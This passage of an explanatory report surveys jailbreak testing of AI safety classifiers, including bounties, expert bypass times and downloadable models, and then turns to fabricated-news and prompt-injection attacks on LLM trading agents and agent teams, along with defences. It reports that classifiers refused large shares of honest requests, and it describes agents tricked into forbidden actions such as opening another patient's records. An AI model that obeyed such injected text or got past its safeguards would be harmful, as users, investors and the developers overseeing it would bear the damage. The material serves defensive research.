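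| False-alarm rate | Honest requests blocked per day | Honest requests blocked per harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 5 |
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 40 |
| 3.7% | 370,000 | 389 |

With a harmful share *b*, a detection rate *t* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of blocked requests that are really harmful is

*bt* / [*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

In the middle row, 2.4% of blocked requests are harmful, so more than 97 of every 100 are honest. The share of all requests that are harmful is invented, but the false-alarm rates are real. The lowest is the rate Cunningham and colleagues reported for their newer classifiers. The middle one is the increase in refusals that Anthropic's older system caused in a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations. The highest comes from *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. At that rate, the detector caught only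 59.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 95% in the example. Another detector in the study caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, which would make a chatbot useless.

The 5% that get through amount to 50 harmful requests a day. A blocked attacker can also rephrase the request and try again. If each new version had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 versions would succeed is 64%. A developer can tighten the classifier, but most of the extra refusals affect people like the novelist in the British survey who wanted help with a gory scene.

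A strict filter can still be right for some topics, because wrongly blocking a request and wrongly allowing one can do very different amounts of harm. Blocking 40 honest chemistry questions may be justified if it stops one person who is serious about a nerve agent. Anthropic made a similar judgement with Fable 5. Few developers would accept that trade-off for insults or explicit song lyrics, so restrictions on these are looser and people get past them sooner.

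### Whether the early models were simply untested

A simpler explanation, which fits some of the evidence, is that companies tested the first chatbots too little before releasing them. Asking for a forbidden text as fiction or as a poem is an obvious trick, and it worked on ChatGPT in the first week after release.

Poor testing is probably not the main cause, because thoroughly tested models were bypassed too. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had both undergone extensive red teaming, and their developers had already updated them against known jailbreaks. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Yet when Wei and colleagues tried 28 attacks on 32 forbidden requests, at least one attack worked on each model for every request. Many of those requests came from the companies' own testing, so the developers had known about them. Wei and colleagues also tried their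 three best attacks on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked for 96% of these requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

Testing still had an effect. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, including popular ones from JailbreakChat that often worked on GPT-4, probably because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. The training was rather imprecise, since Claude refused even a harmless question inside one of those role-plays, and attackers could get around it with a different kind of trick.

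Fable 5 is a harder test of this explanation. Red teamers tested it for a long time and found no universal jailbreak, yet Amazon's researchers found a narrow one within days. More testing probably removes the crude, general tricks that worked on ChatGPT in 2022, but it is much less likely to find every narrow one, especially those that look like a programmer's ordinary request to fix code.

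## How much effort a bypass takes in controlled tests

A screenshot of a jailbreak doesn't show whether it took an amateur ten minutes or specialists a month. Organisers of controlled tests can tell the difference because they know who took part, what counted as a success and how many attempts failed. Their results suggest that bypasses have become much harder to find since early 2025 on some companies' models and for a few dangerous subjects, but ten minutes can still be enough for other models or subjects.

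### Anthropic's bounty and automated test

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large trial of Anthropic's safety classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what users may and may not ask for. A language model writes training examples from these rules, so Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating more examples.

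Anthropic ran the trial with HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for people who find security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 became active, which meant sending at least 15 messages and triggering the classifiers at least three times. Participants tried to get Claude to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. To grade the answers, Anthropic listed the main points in answers from a model without safety training. An answer succeeded if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from that model. Participants knew how the system worked and, for most of the trial, could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

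The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on bypass attempts (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers at least as detailed as the unrestricted model's, no report had more than five.

This was a strong result, but the classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product. The best reports also owed much of their success to the grading. Some participants softened a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that scored points through length alone. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software error had let participants see text that the classifier had already flagged. Anthropic paid out once a report reached half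 the unrestricted model's score, so participants had little reason to look for a better attack.

Sharma and colleagues trained new classifiers that refused far less often than their earlier ones, then ran an automated test. They assembled 5,681 jailbreak attempts on ten questions about chemical weapons, using techniques they had kept out of the training data, and discarded any prompt that failed even on an unrestricted model. Against Claude with safety training alone, 86% of the attempts succeeded, and adding the classifiers reduced this to fewer than 5%. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%. However, the prompts were fixed, so the test did not include attackers who change tactics after being blocked, as a person would.

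For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude protected by classifiers. The challenge set eight questions as successive levels. By the company's count, 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours. Four passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak. The bounty's clean record after thousands of hours therefore did not guarantee that the next few thousand would be clean too.

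### The 2026 classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues repeated the bounty on four successive designs, with eight weapons questions instead of ten. They called a jailbreak high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model, and universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | High-risk jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
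|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier, then an accurate one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Newest design, with a detector inside the main model | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The trend is encouraging, but the last row is based on a single jailbreak. If the newest design were as weak as the oldest, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as good as the design before it, they would produce one or none almost half the time. These figures assume that every attempt had the same chance of success, but participants varied in skill, and Anthropic changed the questions, the payments and the protected model between rounds.

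Time is a second measure, and it shows a less consistent trend. The people who found the four universal jailbreaks of the oldest design reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only one against the second design took 100 hours. For the newest design, participants spent a total of about 1,736 hours, but the person who found the one high-risk jailbreak needed only 30. A defender may care about the total because it indicates how much effort a whole community has to spend, but a skilled attacker will care more about the 30 hours.

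Bounties also miss jailbreaks found by people who don't enter them. The bounty for the third design found no universal jailbreaks, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Attackers who study a published defence and adapt to it usually get past it eventually.

Some bypasses also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, using two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. A person who used these attacks to ask about weapons would get through the classifier but receive many more wrong answers, and a beginner could not tell which ones were wrong. The gap between the two scores suggests that a better attack might reduce accuracy even less.

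### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic tested its own product in all these trials. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models from several companies since November 2023, and it records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. By the time the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, that time had risen from minutes in earlier tests to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025).

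Davies (2025), speaking as a member of the institute in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, said the time needed for a bypass rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. This is a 42-fold increase, which agrees with the other account, but it applies only to some models. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, notes that protection still varied between companies and that testers could bypass every system in some way.

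Seven hours is less than one working day. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, the expert time needed for a universal jailbreak would have risen from about $33 to $1,400. That increase would deter someone who is merely curious, but a criminal group could easily pay it. An amateur would probably need much longer than seven hours, because the institute's staff do this for a living and reuse methods across models.

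Davies also compared models' capability with their resistance to jailbreaks. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). He concluded that the gains came from engineering effort and that developers cannot expect a more capable model to be safer. The July 2026 results fit this conclusion. The institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, while testers had found none in Fable 5 before its release. The two models came out about a month apart, so the difference comes more from the companies' safeguards than from general progress.

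### Contests against AI agents

Agents give an attacker more ways to succeed because they can take actions as well as write text. Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, ran a public contest on Gray Swan Arena, a website where people compete for money to break AI systems. Participants attacked 22 models acting as agents in 44 realistic settings. An attack succeeded if the agent's action or answer violated its policy. In one example, a user talked a medical assistant into opening another patient's records with a tool it should not have used.

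Contest participants submitted about 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000, or roughly 3.3%, succeeded. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would have a 97% chance of producing at least one success, and Zou and colleagues found that most agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. The contest's rate equals 3,300 successes per 100,000 attempts, compared with 0.5 for Anthropic's newest classifiers. But an attack in the contest needed to cause only one forbidden action, while a high-risk jailbreak in the bounty had to answer at least six weapons questions in detail.

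The contest's organisers called the attacks prompt injections, but some, like the one on the medical assistant, were jailbreaks because the user typed them. The contest also measured rule-breaking, so it would not have counted the false news reports in Wang and Saxena's tests, which misled the agents without getting them to break any rules.

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a smaller contest, a ten-day event that HackerOne ran with the training company Hack The Box in September 2025. Of 504 people who registered, 217 took part in its 11 challenges. About 98% of participants solved the introductory task, which had simple restrictions, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. The layers clearly slowed people down, but a real attack needs only one person who can get through them. Tasks that required the model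 to write something forbidden had a success rate of 82.5%, compared with 74.6% for tasks that required it to reveal protected data.

### The models of late 2026

GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, but the next release did somewhat worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November, reports that jailbreak resistance fell during development. OpenAI then adjusted the point at which both models refuse high-risk requests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the card, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly but describes the problem as only partly mitigated. Developers evidently cannot rely on safety training to carry over from one model to the next.

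An outside test shows how a loss of refusals can stay hidden. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received early versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a task in which an agent tries to get past the safety checks on orders for custom DNA. With OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, the first version refused only 2.1% of the requests, while earlier models had refused all of them under the same conditions. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and a version it received on 6 November refused 100%.

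Versions with the full safeguards had also refused 100% of requests from the start, because the classifiers blocked what the model would have answered. A test of the finished product alone would have missed the weakness, and anyone who got past the classifiers would have met almost no resistance from the model. However, SecureBio sent ordinary benchmark requests, so its 100% doesn't measure how well the model would resist a determined jailbreaker.

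Anthropic's recent system cards describe jailbreaks by severity. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Critical is the top level of Anthropic's July scale, so this does not rule out jailbreaks of high severity or below. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, though it expected fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

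The company also relaxed one of its restrictions. Fable 5 refused to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so in June users needed a jailbreak to get that kind of help. By September, Fable 5.1 would do it for any user who asked. A fall in the number of jailbreaks can therefore mean that a developer has strengthened its restrictions or that it has removed some of them. Testers can't tell which from a success rate unless they keep the list of forbidden requests fixed.

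Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. As before, the public gets the version with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A universal jailbreak in either subject would give a member of the public something close to what Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations.

The work a jailbroken model can save an attacker is growing. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the model card's account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on hard research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the less capable Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which technical details mattered. Even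 so, an attacker is no worse off if a jailbreak takes twice as long to find but saves twice as much work.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic's classifiers are perhaps the best documented in the industry, but the company evidently did not consider them good enough for the models it planned to release next.

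### Why protection is uneven

Davies reported that the institute's experts needed five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. One reason for the gap is that classifiers cover particular subjects. For Fable 5, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of that model's card on the forum LessWrong, they covered biology, cybersecurity and the development of advanced AI models. A request outside such subjects mostly meets safety training, which does little against a practised attacker. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of attacks from their bounty, a model without safety training gave way to about 16% of them and a safety-trained one to about 14%. Adding the two classifiers brought the figure down to 0.5%. (All the rates are low because many participants had watered down their questions.)

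Developers could train classifiers for more subjects, and the computation required is no longer much of an obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues' newest design uses about a fortieth as much computation as their single combined classifier. False alarms are a harder problem. Questions about nerve agents are rare in ordinary conversation, and the harmless ones mostly come from a small group of chemists and students. Persuasive letters are common, though, and a fraudster's may differ from a charity's only in whether it is true, which the classifier cannot check.

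The kind of harm matters too. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner needs detailed and correct help with nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, matching their best participant's six questions out of ten. If a partial answer always meant failure, the chance of completing *n* steps would be

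0.6ⁿ

or 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. Partial answers do help somewhat, and a person can try a failed question again, so the true chances would be higher. But a classifier can do a great deal of good here while stopping only some of the answers. With an insult, a fake intimate image or a fraudulent letter, the first answer that gets through already does the harm.

Their results also varied within one subject. Only four reports contained an answer to the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. A tester who happened to choose easy questions would have found the same system much weaker.

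### Models that anyone can download

Protections outside the model, such as classifiers and account monitoring, run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover a model that people run on their own computers. Only the safety training comes with the downloaded weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), and further training can remove it.

Davies found such models 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. At that ratio, if a jailbreak took five hours on a closed model, it would take 20 minutes on one of these. The figure understates the difference for people with the technical skill to train the refusals away, because they then no longer need a jailbreak. They can also repeat the work as often as they like, since nobody can ban their account. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 for everyone within hours of the government's order, but no developer can recall a file that thousands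 of people have copied.

For these models, time to first jailbreak is therefore the wrong measure of safety, and OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss was a better one. If even the worst version of a model can't help much with a weapon, it hardly matters how quickly someone can jailbreak it. That condition becomes harder to meet as downloadable models improve, and strong safeguards on closed models don't make it easier.

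### What a higher cost buys

This record can be read in two ways. The first is that a system becomes more secure as bypassing it takes more effort, just as bank vaults are rated by how long they resist a drill. The formal limits on safety training and filtering suggest that some bypass will always exist, so developers can only change how much effort it takes. Raising the time a universal jailbreak takes from ten minutes to seven hours will stop most of the people who pasted DAN into ChatGPT for fun.

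A bypass that takes many attempts also makes the attacker easier to detect. Bounty participants can send thousands of suspicious messages without losing their accounts, but an ordinary user who did so would risk a ban. Developers can also respond to jailbreaks they learn about, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report on Fable 5.

The opposing view is that one success is enough, because others can copy a jailbreak with almost no effort once someone has found it. If an expert charges $200 an hour and needs 100 hours, a jailbreak costs $20,000, which a criminal service like Kriminal.ai could recover from 1,000 customers at $20 each. Repairs weaken this argument but don't defeat it. If the developer blocks the technique after three weeks, the service has had three weeks of access for $20,000 and must pay for a new jailbreak, so its profit depends on how long it can keep the method hidden.

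Which view is right depends on the threat. The first view fits casual misuse, beginners who need dozens of correct answers in a row, and attackers whom the developer can watch and cut off. It fits biological weapons better than most subjects, because the safeguards there are strongest and the work is long, though a single successful group could do enough damage to outweigh thousands of failures. The second view fits states and well-funded criminals, who can easily afford even 100 hours of expert work. It also fits secrets that can't be taken back once a model reveals them, and harms that need only one answer or action. For an agent with access to money, a 3.3% success rate is little protection if the attacker can try a hundred times and one success is enough to empty the account.

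## Experiments that feed crafted inputs to trading systems

Researchers have fed misleading inputs to trading programs since at least 2020, several years before brokers let customers connect a language model to their accounts.

### Before trading agents

The early experiments manipulated numerical inputs. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, studied a trader who places misleading orders to make machine-learning price predictors err. They looked for small attacks because larger ones cost more. Miot (2021), in *Adversarial trading*, tried the idea on a simulated order book and found that it could hurt some other participants. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) assumed a stronger attacker, who can alter the market data on its way to the program. It used past data to compute one small disturbance meant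 to push predictions in a chosen direction whatever the current prices were, and tested it on three prediction models, with and without knowledge of their internals.

In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) manipulated text instead of numbers. They added one altered tweet, close in meaning to a real one, to the input of three stock predictors, which caused significant losses in simulated trading.

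Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, attacked a trading system in which a language model scores the tone of headlines. The attacker can change headlines about one company on a single day. One method replaces some letters in the company's name with look-alikes from another alphabet, so the model fails to connect the headline with the stock. The other adds text, invisible to human readers, that reverses the headline's tone. FinBERT, a model trained on financial text, failed on 99% of the headlines with look-alike letters and 67% of those with hidden text. One day of attacks in a 14-month simulation cut annual returns by up to 17.7 percentage points. The average loss was 3.67 points, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). The system still made a profit, so its owner might never have noticed the attack.

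The hidden text contained false evidence and no instruction, so this was a fabricated-news attack that only a machine could read. It required access to the headline, which a dishonest editor or an intruder in the publisher's systems would have. Ordinary software could probably remove invisible text and convert look-alike letters before the model reads anything, but that would not help against a false report written in plain words.

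### An attacker who can only post

Wang and Saxena studied an attacker who has only a public social media account. He doesn't know which model the trading agent uses or what its instructions are, and he has no money to trade with. The agent runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and is instructed to follow trends, which means buying when the price is above its recent averages.

The researchers wrote 62 short texts. Of these, 25 vary the technique: a factual claim, a vague report of changing mood, selected evidence, invented technical indicators, or apparent agreement among several sources. The other 37 vary the event, from takeovers to lawsuits. Including all the side experiments, they collected about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks. The main test had five techniques, five texts for each, 15 stocks and ten repetitions:

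5 × 5 × 15 × 10 = 3,750 runs

Fabricated news changed the decision in 61.7% of these runs. Prompt injections changed it in 13.8% of a further 3,000 runs. A quarter of the injection runs were attempts to misuse tools that the agent did not have, and without those runs the figure is 16.2%. When the researchers repeated the decisions 150 times without an attack, none changed, so chance doesn't explain the results. They did not test whether adding a harmless paragraph would also change some decisions.

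Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's purpose. An instruction to forget the trading policy conflicts with the rest of the prompt, whereas a report of bad news does not. Factual claims had the highest success rate, at 79.1%, and reports of changing mood had the lowest, at 50.7%. Two claims about executives in trouble changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every repetition. With only 15 stocks, the 95% confidence interval for that result is 78% to 100%.

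One false claim about a stock went from working every time to never working when the researchers removed either its source or its signs of urgency, leaving the claim itself unchanged. Adding a phrase such as "unconfirmed" cut the success rate of the claims by 60–80%. The agent evidently reacted to signs of credibility that anyone can type. But the drop from 100% to 0% comes from a single claim, with five repetitions of each wording, and the agent's answers hardly vary between repetitions. The result therefore shows that a few words can decide the outcome, but not how often they do.

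The success of an attack also depended on what the agent would otherwise have done. Invented indicators succeeded 91% of the time when it would have done nothing, but only 12% when it was about to buy, because the prompt then already contained real indicators in favour of buying and the invented ones mostly favoured buying too. A factual claim changed 69% of decisions to do nothing and all the decisions to buy. No attack changed the agent's decision when it already owned the stock, but this is weak evidence of resistance because the agent was going to sell anyway, so news meant to make it sell could not count as a success.

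The success rate also varied by stock, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, a wider range than between the best and worst techniques. This partly depended on what the agent would otherwise have done, as the rate averaged 68% for the ten stocks it would have left alone and 48% for the five it would have bought. In a separate test, setting the agent to trade cautiously reduced the average from 70% to 28%. This setting stopped every attack on three stocks but gave little or no protection on the two the agent was already inclined to buy.

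To profit, an attacker also needs the decision to change in a particular direction. In the test of different events, 69 changed decisions missed the intended action, but only nine of those went the opposite way. In the other 60, the agent cancelled a purchase when the attacker had wanted a sale, which still helps someone betting that the price will fall.

A single false claim still succeeded every time on the three stocks tested when the researchers surrounded it with up to 240 other headlines. However, these headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the claim. The agent did check which company a story was about, and a story naming a different company changed only 7% of decisions.

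### Larger models and teams of agents

Wang and Saxena repeated five of the strongest attacks on two larger OpenAI models, using five stocks:

| Model | Factual claim | Changing mood | Invented indicators | Several sources | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

Two of the five attacks were factual claims, so that category counts twice in the last column. GPT-4o resisted invented indicators, probably because it compared them with the real ones in its prompt. It had nothing to compare a false claim of an arrest with. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, ignored the factual claims when it had no position in the stock but often sold when it had one. OpenAI had released GPT-5 more than a year before the study, though the study calls it a frontier model. None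 of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, so the results don't show how the best models of late 2026 would do.

The way testers present the false story can also make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the story came last and was labeled as adversarial, but it changed 46% of its decisions when the same story came first as an ordinary headline. Models from Google and OpenAI changed 60–72% of their decisions in that headline test, which used the 12 stories that had worked best on the original agent.

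Developers can also split the work among several agents, and Wang and Saxena tried three arrangements on eight stocks. In the first, a chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader. In the second, three analysts report separately to an aggregator, which summarises their views for the trader. In the third, three analysts debate for two rounds before the trader decides. The attack succeeded in 75% of runs against a single agent, 28% against the chain, 9% against the aggregator and 74% against the debate.

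The false story appeared in at least one agent's output in every run, so none of the teams filtered it out. When the team used an aggregator, the story reached the trader as one doubtful point in a summary, and the trader usually declined to act. In the debate, the analysts repeated it to one another until it looked like a consensus. Each figure comes from 200 runs with only one text per technique, but the choice of texts probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one between 9% and 74%.

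### Attacks on four roles

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, built a larger team of models, organised like a trading firm. Analysts read news, social media and market data. Two researchers argue for and against buying, traders propose a decision, and a risk manager makes the final one. The team made one decision a day on each of Bitcoin, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Apple for the 61 trading days of early 2026, 305 decisions in total. All these dates fall after the models' training data ends, so the models could not have remembered how prices moved.

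Each attack aims to make the team either buy or sell, and it succeeds only if the team's final decision is that action. Days on which the team would have taken that action anyway don't count, which leaves up to 225 decisions for attacks aimed at selling and 183 for those aimed at buying.

| Attack | Role attacked | Success when aimed at selling | Success when aimed at buying | Average change in final capital per attempt |
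|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news articles | News analyst | 21.8% | 19.1% | +$4 |
| Instructions hidden in posts | Social media analyst | 29.8% | 24.0% | −$30 |
| One-sided arguments | Researcher | 41.9% | 53.3% | −$60 |
| Reversed objective | Trader | 18.0% | 13.8% | +$40 |
| False order to suspend risk rules | Risk manager | 95.5% | 98.9% | −$43 |

An outsider could carry out only the first two attacks. The other three require tampering with the text that an agent inside the system receives. Na and colleagues call the last one jailbreaking, although the attacker is an intruder or insider rather than an ordinary user. It nearly always worked, because no other agent checked the risk manager's decision. That is a reason not to give one agent both the safety checks and the final decision. The result doesn't show that risk managers are easier to fool than analysts, since the attack on the risk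 manager was also the most forceful.

The same researchers then compared four simpler teams of three analysts. When GPT-4.1 ran the team and the analysts decided by majority vote, false news produced a sale on 0.7% of the available days but a purchase on 44.2%. One misled analyst cannot outvote two others. But on 44.6% of the days in the buying test, at least one of the other analysts already favoured buying, so one more vote was enough for a majority. A voting system's results can therefore vary widely between tests, depending on how often the honest members agree.

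### Changed decisions and lost money

The last column of the table is in dollars, on a starting capital of $100,000. Na and colleagues calculated it by changing one day's decision at a time, replaying the rest of the quarter and comparing the final capital. The false order to the risk manager changed 97.2% of decisions, but the typical successful attack lost no money. The simulated account always has either all its money in the asset or none, so an order to buy has no effect if it is already invested. When a changed decision does lead to a trade, the result depends on what the price does next. Reversing the trader's objective made money on average because of a few lucky days, but the typical successful attack lost $85.

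Attacks that lasted the whole quarter reduced returns more. Without an attack, the team using majority voting beat buying and holding the five assets by 12.27 percentage points. Daily false news meant to make the team buy cut this lead to 0.27 points. Some of that drop comes from using buy-and-hold as the benchmark, because a team that an attacker keeps persuading to buy ends up following the same strategy.

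Liu and colleagues found a similar mismatch on 60 days of Bitcoin trading. Their agent earned 23.5% without an attack and 22.3% under their strongest one, which changed 16 of the 60 decisions. Three weaker attacks, one of which used Pliny's public jailbreak prompts to write the false stories, changed 9 to 13 decisions and raised the agent's return to 40% to 53%. Mistaken trades can make money in a rising market, and over 60 days a few trades determine the total return.

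In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a victim with $10,000 of his own and $10,000 borrowed gained an average of $1,309 when an attacker repeatedly urged the agent to buy over two months. Most of that average gain came from one stock. A campaign of bad news cost the victim $309. The attacker controlled the agent's trades, but whether the victim lost money depended on the market. Even the victims who gained were exposed to much more risk than they had chosen. The buying campaign increased the account's largest fall in value along the way by an average of 7.9 percentage points.

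An attack can therefore succeed often without causing large losses. These methods are unreliable for hurting a particular investor, but changing agents' decisions is enough for an attacker who wants to know in advance what many of them will buy.

### Why the two main studies disagree

Wang and Saxena found fabricated news more than four times as effective as prompt injection. In Na and colleagues' team, prompt injection did slightly better than false news. The studies differ in several ways at once:

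| | Wang and Saxena | Na and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads the text | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
| Agents that make the decision | One | A team with four roles |
| Manipulated content | One added item | 10% of articles or posts |
| What counts as success | Any change in action or number of shares | Only the action the attacker wanted |
| Prompt injection | 14% | 24–30% |
| Fabricated news | 62% | 19–22% |

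Differences in how the two studies define success explain little of this gap. If only changes that matched the attacker's aim counted, the rate in Wang and Saxena's test of different events would fall from 55% to 48%, which is still more than twice the rate for false news in the other study.

The share of manipulated content doesn't explain much either. A single claim among 240 headlines worked every time on the lone agent, while replacing 80% of the articles raised the team's rate for buying from 19.1% to only 30.6%. But the share did affect how the attacks ranked. With 40% of the content manipulated, false news succeeded on 28.4% of days and prompt injection on 19.1%, so the ranking in Na and colleagues' main results holds only for some settings.

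The number of agents probably explains most of the difference in the success rates for false news. When Wang and Saxena passed their own stories through several agents, success fell to 28% with a chain and 9% with an aggregator, close to the larger team's rate. They did not test prompt injections on those teams, so nobody knows whether the ranking would also have changed.

The ranking more likely reflects the instructions in the injections. Most of Wang and Saxena's injections told the agent to abandon its role or its trading rules. Na and colleagues' hidden text told an analyst how to weigh the post it was reading and which way to lean in its conclusion. An analyst can follow those instructions and still do its job, so it is less likely to resist them. Na and colleagues' false articles were also at a disadvantage because each kept the sentiment score of the real article it replaced, so a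 story about strong earnings could have a lukewarm score.

Which attack works better also depends on the model. In the comparison of the four simpler teams, injection beat false news in all eight pairs of results with GPT-4.1, but in only four of the eight with Qwen3, where false news won the other four. The original gap is also small. If the two attacks were equally effective, a difference as large as the one between 21.8% and 29.8% for selling would arise by chance about 5% of the time, and the difference for buying about 25% of the time. Repeating the role tests with identical settings changed the rates by several points.

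So the studies contradict each other less than their headline figures suggest. An agent that decides alone is very easy to mislead with a false claim but fairly resistant to crude commands. Neither study supports a general rule about which attack is stronger, and a developer who tested only one kind of attack would miss a weakness.

### Defences in the experiments

The simplest defence is to show the agent more evidence. When Liu and colleagues gave their agent a summary of recent prices and similar past periods, the attack changed 11 of 60 decisions, down from 16 without it. The summary helps when a story conflicts with the market's recent behaviour, but it can't help much against a report of a new event, because past prices would look the same whether the report was true or false.

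A rigid procedure may limit the damage. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) fed a month of coordinated false news to two agents trading about 100 large technology-heavy stocks. One agent chose its own tools and steps. Its return fell from 11.6% with real news to 5.3%, and at one point it had 77% of its money in a single stock. The other followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. It earned 5.8% and never put more than 19% in one stock. The comparison doesn't include a run of this agent without false news, so we don't know how much the false news reduced its return. Yan and colleagues attribute its stability to the fixed sequence, but think the false stories still influenced its decisions.

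*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested how a team should combine its analysts' reports. It used posts about Apple from November 2021 and varied the share that came from an attacker. Attacker posts with random opinions did little harm, but relentlessly negative ones reduced the month's return by 0.6 percentage points when they made up 15% of what the social media analyst read, and by 4.4 points at 75%. A single agent that read everything itself lost between 5.2 and 6.2 points.

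Two designs kept the loss to 1.3 points or less. In one, separate agents made the case for and against the stock before another weighed them. In the other, three agents compared overlapping parts of the evidence, and a fourth gave less weight to whichever agent disagreed with the others. The attacker could reach only social media, so the other analysts' sources were not tampered with, an advantage for both designs that a real team might lack. The test also covered only one stock in one month, and in a falling market the negative posts might have been right by accident.

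Together with the failure of debate and the mixed results of voting, this suggests that extra agents help when they bring separate evidence and another agent has to weigh it, and are much less useful when they read the same feed and talk to one another. Wang and Saxena note that even their three separate analysts read a single feed, so their aggregator did not get independent confirmation. They expect agreement between unrelated sources to protect better, but did not test this. In their earlier review of 15 academic trading agents, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), they found none that both verified a news item's source and compared the item with other outlets.

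A filter that reads only the story can't distinguish a true report of an arrest from a false one that uses the same words, so it has to block both or pass both. If it looked for urgent language and named sources, it would block the most effective false stories but also much of the real breaking news. Accurate numbers don't guarantee safety either. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which a pricing agent set different prices after a rival changed only how market data was presented.

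Because of this, Wang and Saxena want developers to limit what an agent can do with unconfirmed news. For example, ordinary code could stop an agent from committing more than a tenth of its buying power until a second source confirms a story. The agent would still act on a false story, but it would trade $2,000 instead of $16,000. It would also react weakly to real news, and the few minutes in which that news is valuable may pass before a second source confirms it. Wang and Saxena built a tool for measuring both effects but have not published results for this kind of cap.

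### From one agent to a market price

One misled agent makes no difference to a stock's price, but many agents may read the same post. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, each false story that urged buying made the agent place orders worth about $16,000, which was 80% of the money available to it. If 10,000 such agents react in the same way, they place

10,000 × $16,000 = $160 million

of orders. The effect depends on how much of the stock normally changes hands. Traders often estimate it with the square-root rule, a rule of thumb drawn from records of large orders:

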